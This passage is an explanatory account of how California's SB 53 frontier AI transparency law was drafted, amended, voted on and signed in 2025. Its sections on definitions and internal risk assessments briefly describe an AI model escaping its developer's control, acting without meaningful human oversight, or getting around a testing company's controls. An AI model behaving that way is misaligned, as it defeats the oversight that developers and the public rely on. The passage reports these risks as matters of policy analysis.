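A consortium of 14 people would write a plan for CalCompute by 1 January 2027 if the Legislature funded the work. The bill did not require developers to test their models or publish safety plans.

The first Senate committee's analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), lists 12 supporters and no opponents. The Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 13 to 0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of bills expected to be uncontroversial.

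The Senate passed SB 53 on 28 May by 37 votes to 0. The other three senators, Democrats Sabrina Cervantes, Monique Limón and Eloise Gómez Reyes, had no vote recorded, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). All ten Republicans voted aye. So did the seven senators still in the chamber who had voted against SB 1047 the previous August, including Josh Becker and the Republican leader, Brian Jones. They may not have changed their minds about AI regulation, since SB 53 left out almost everything developers had opposed in 2024.

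### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom had set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, led it. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, three weeks after the Senate's vote.

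The report gave Wiener a basis for a bill, though it did not endorse any. It described its approach as "trust but verify" and recommended that developers disclose the risks of their models and how they address them. It also favoured an accident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It suggested that whistleblower protections cover reports of dangerous but legal conduct, because an employee may notice a serious risk even when no law has been broken.

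Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence. The report found the evidence for some of the worst risks, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, to be "unclear but growing". That is a better argument for making companies share what they know, as SB 53 does, than for letting the state block a model.

### The July expansion

In July Wiener announced that he was turning the bill into "a broader effort to boost transparency", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported. Amendments on 8 July required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report for each model and tell the Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days. Wiener's office said this would legally require what several Californian developers already did voluntarily.

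The new text required a developer to explain whether and how it dealt with catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 1047, it did not set a safety standard, and the state could not stop a release over a poor explanation.

The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on 16 July and added several requirements. The most important was a yearly audit by an outside firm to check whether a developer was following its own protocol. Audits would start in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but they wouldn't need to be able to. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

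### The September text

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 1 on 29 August. The 2 September version no longer included the audit requirement, which had been in the bill for less than two months. Larger changes followed on 5 September. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, later told the privacy committee that the last round of changes resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others.

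The Assembly's floor analysis, Bennett's *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 changes since the July committee vote. These are the main ones:

| | July, after the committee | 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Developers below that threshold | No duty to publish | Short transparency report |
| Published safety plan | Protocol "in specific detail" | Framework describing the developer's approach |
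| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |

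The September text defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly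 available in much the same form. The text of 8 July had set the threshold at 100 people, so the bill had become stricter in this respect.

Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering, among other things, how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they use outside evaluators and how they keep unreleased models from being stolen. They must review it every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for it within 30 days. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

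The law also requires the companies to follow the framework. The Attorney General can therefore enforce a company's voluntary promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A model can be dangerous before the public has access to it, for example if it gets around the controls of the company testing it.

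Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The September amendments narrowed the definition of an incident. The 8 July text required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The final text covers a theft only if it causes death or injury. The state may therefore not learn of a stolen model until it has done harm, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft itself within 72 hours.

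The whistleblower protections had become narrower in some ways since the Senate passed them in May. They now covered only employees whose jobs included assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a danger while working on something else might not qualify.

### The final week in the Assembly

The Assembly had rewritten the bill on the floor, so it went back to the privacy committee under Assembly Rule 77.2. The daily file of the California State Assembly (2025) dates the referral to 8 September, four days before the Legislature's deadline.

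At the hearing on 11 September, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, argued for CalCompute. She said Stanford had only about 300 of the specialised chips needed for large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A lobbyist for Anthropic registered the company's support. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, but its representative thanked him for his work and referred members to its letter.

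Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked most of the questions. She asked whether people with bad intentions would obey the law, and whether some of them might work at companies below the $500 million threshold. Wiener conceded that someone could always "go rogue". He said the bill targeted the few laboratories able to train such large models, and that he did not want to put the same duties on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that whistleblowers could alert the state to dangers that a company would not admit to.

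Dixon also asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Their silence was a big change from their opposition to SB 1047.

The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, with Dixon in favour. Alexandra Macedo, a Republican, cast the only vote against it. She had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee on 1 July, before Wiener expanded it.

The Assembly passed SB 53 the next day by 59 votes to 7. Only Republicans voted no, and four other Republicans, including Dixon, voted aye. Senate staff prepared an analysis at 10:23 that night, in which they gave the result as 45 to 7 and noted that the roll call was not yet available. Fourteen Assembly members most likely added their ayes later, as the Assembly's rules allow. Senate staff reissued the analysis in July 2026 with the final count and every member's name.

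### The arguments for and against

The Senate's analysis lists nearly 50 supporters, including the California Democratic Party, labour federations, the University of California and many AI safety groups. The eight opponents are all business and technology associations.

Some of the arguments senators could read there described an earlier version of the bill. The opposing argument comes from Chamber of Progress, which had also opposed SB 1047. In its letter, the group objects to a threshold based on $100 million in computing costs, which the September text no longer used. The statement from Wiener's office is also outdated, because it describes companies reporting incidents to the Attorney General. The staff's summary of the bill is accurate on both points.

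The Assembly's analysis includes more recent letters. In one, Anthropic said the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt and would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. The company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It mainly argued that as models became more powerful, companies might be tempted to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with rivals, and that a legal duty on all of them would reduce that temptation.

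This argument is stronger for disclosure than for safety work itself. The law makes it harder for a company to stop publishing its assessments, but a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since a law modelled on its existing practices would cost it less than it would cost a competitor without them.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter against the September text. They made the opponents' best argument, that a revenue threshold was the wrong way to find dangerous models because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build powerful ones. The governor's working group had used the same example when it called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable". Wiener had followed the group's report on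 transparency, incidents and whistleblowers, but not on size thresholds, and the September amendments moved further from the report by raising the revenue threshold.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but the bill's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

The associations also worried that hackers or foreign governments could get hold of the risk summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services. They wanted the bill to say that a developer is not responsible for a model after an unaffiliated company has substantially modified it. They called a $1 million fine for a possible "paperwork error" excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of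 that revenue. For the largest developers, the fine may be too small to matter much, apart from the bad publicity.

### The Senate concurs on 13 September

The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments to SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, with no vote recorded for three senators. The bill was one of those that came up late. Mike McGuire had warned senators on Friday morning that they would work into the evening and might have to wait for bills to become eligible for a vote, according to a CalMatters transcript.

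LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists this vote twice, under 12 and 13 September, but the bill's official history lists it only under 13 September. The Senate probably voted after midnight, in the session that began on Friday, 12 September. *2025 Letters to the Daily Journals* (Micheli, 2025) lists a letter from Wiener about SB 53 on page 3041 of the Senate Journal for 12 September, two pages after the vote. Legislators use such letters to put their understanding of a bill on record.

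The California Senate's daily summary gives vote totals without names. In the May roll call, only three senators had not voted aye, so at least five of the eight who later voted no had switched. If all eight were Republicans, all eight had switched, because every Republican had voted aye in May.

The vote was very likely along party lines. At least five other bills passed 29 to 8 in the same sitting, including one on public financing of election campaigns and one on changes of name and gender. The Senate had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, so the simplest explanation is that 29 Democrats voted yes and 8 Republicans voted no each time, with one Democrat and two Republicans not voting.

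Republicans supported some AI legislation that night. Angelique Ashby's SB 11, another bill on AI technology, passed 37 to 0, while a bill on automated decisions in employment passed 28 to 9. The main change since May was in SB 53 itself. The bill now specified what companies had to publish and allowed the state to fine them, and business groups that had not opposed it in March were asking for changes or for its defeat.

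### Newsom signs the bill

The bill reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said he signed it because the law would protect the public and build trust in AI while innovation continued, and called its requirements "commonsense guardrails".

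SB 53 met two of the objections in Newsom's veto message fairly well. It drew on a report by experts he had chosen, and the Department of Technology would recommend updates to its definitions every year. But it did little about his main objection, that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and applied most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. He probably accepted this partly because the new law asked much less of those companies. Missing a dangerous small model also matters less in a law about disclosure than in one that is supposed to keep dangerous models off the market.

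MultiState (2025) called the law the first of its kind because it regulates companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that develop AI models. Other state bills had mostly targeted businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers.

SB 53 became Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The first official reports on how the law is working are due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services is to summarise incidents and the Attorney General is to summarise whistleblower reports, both in anonymised form, and the Department of Technology is to give its first advice on whether the law's thresholds are still appropriate. The plan for CalCompute is due the same day, but only if the Legislature has funded it.
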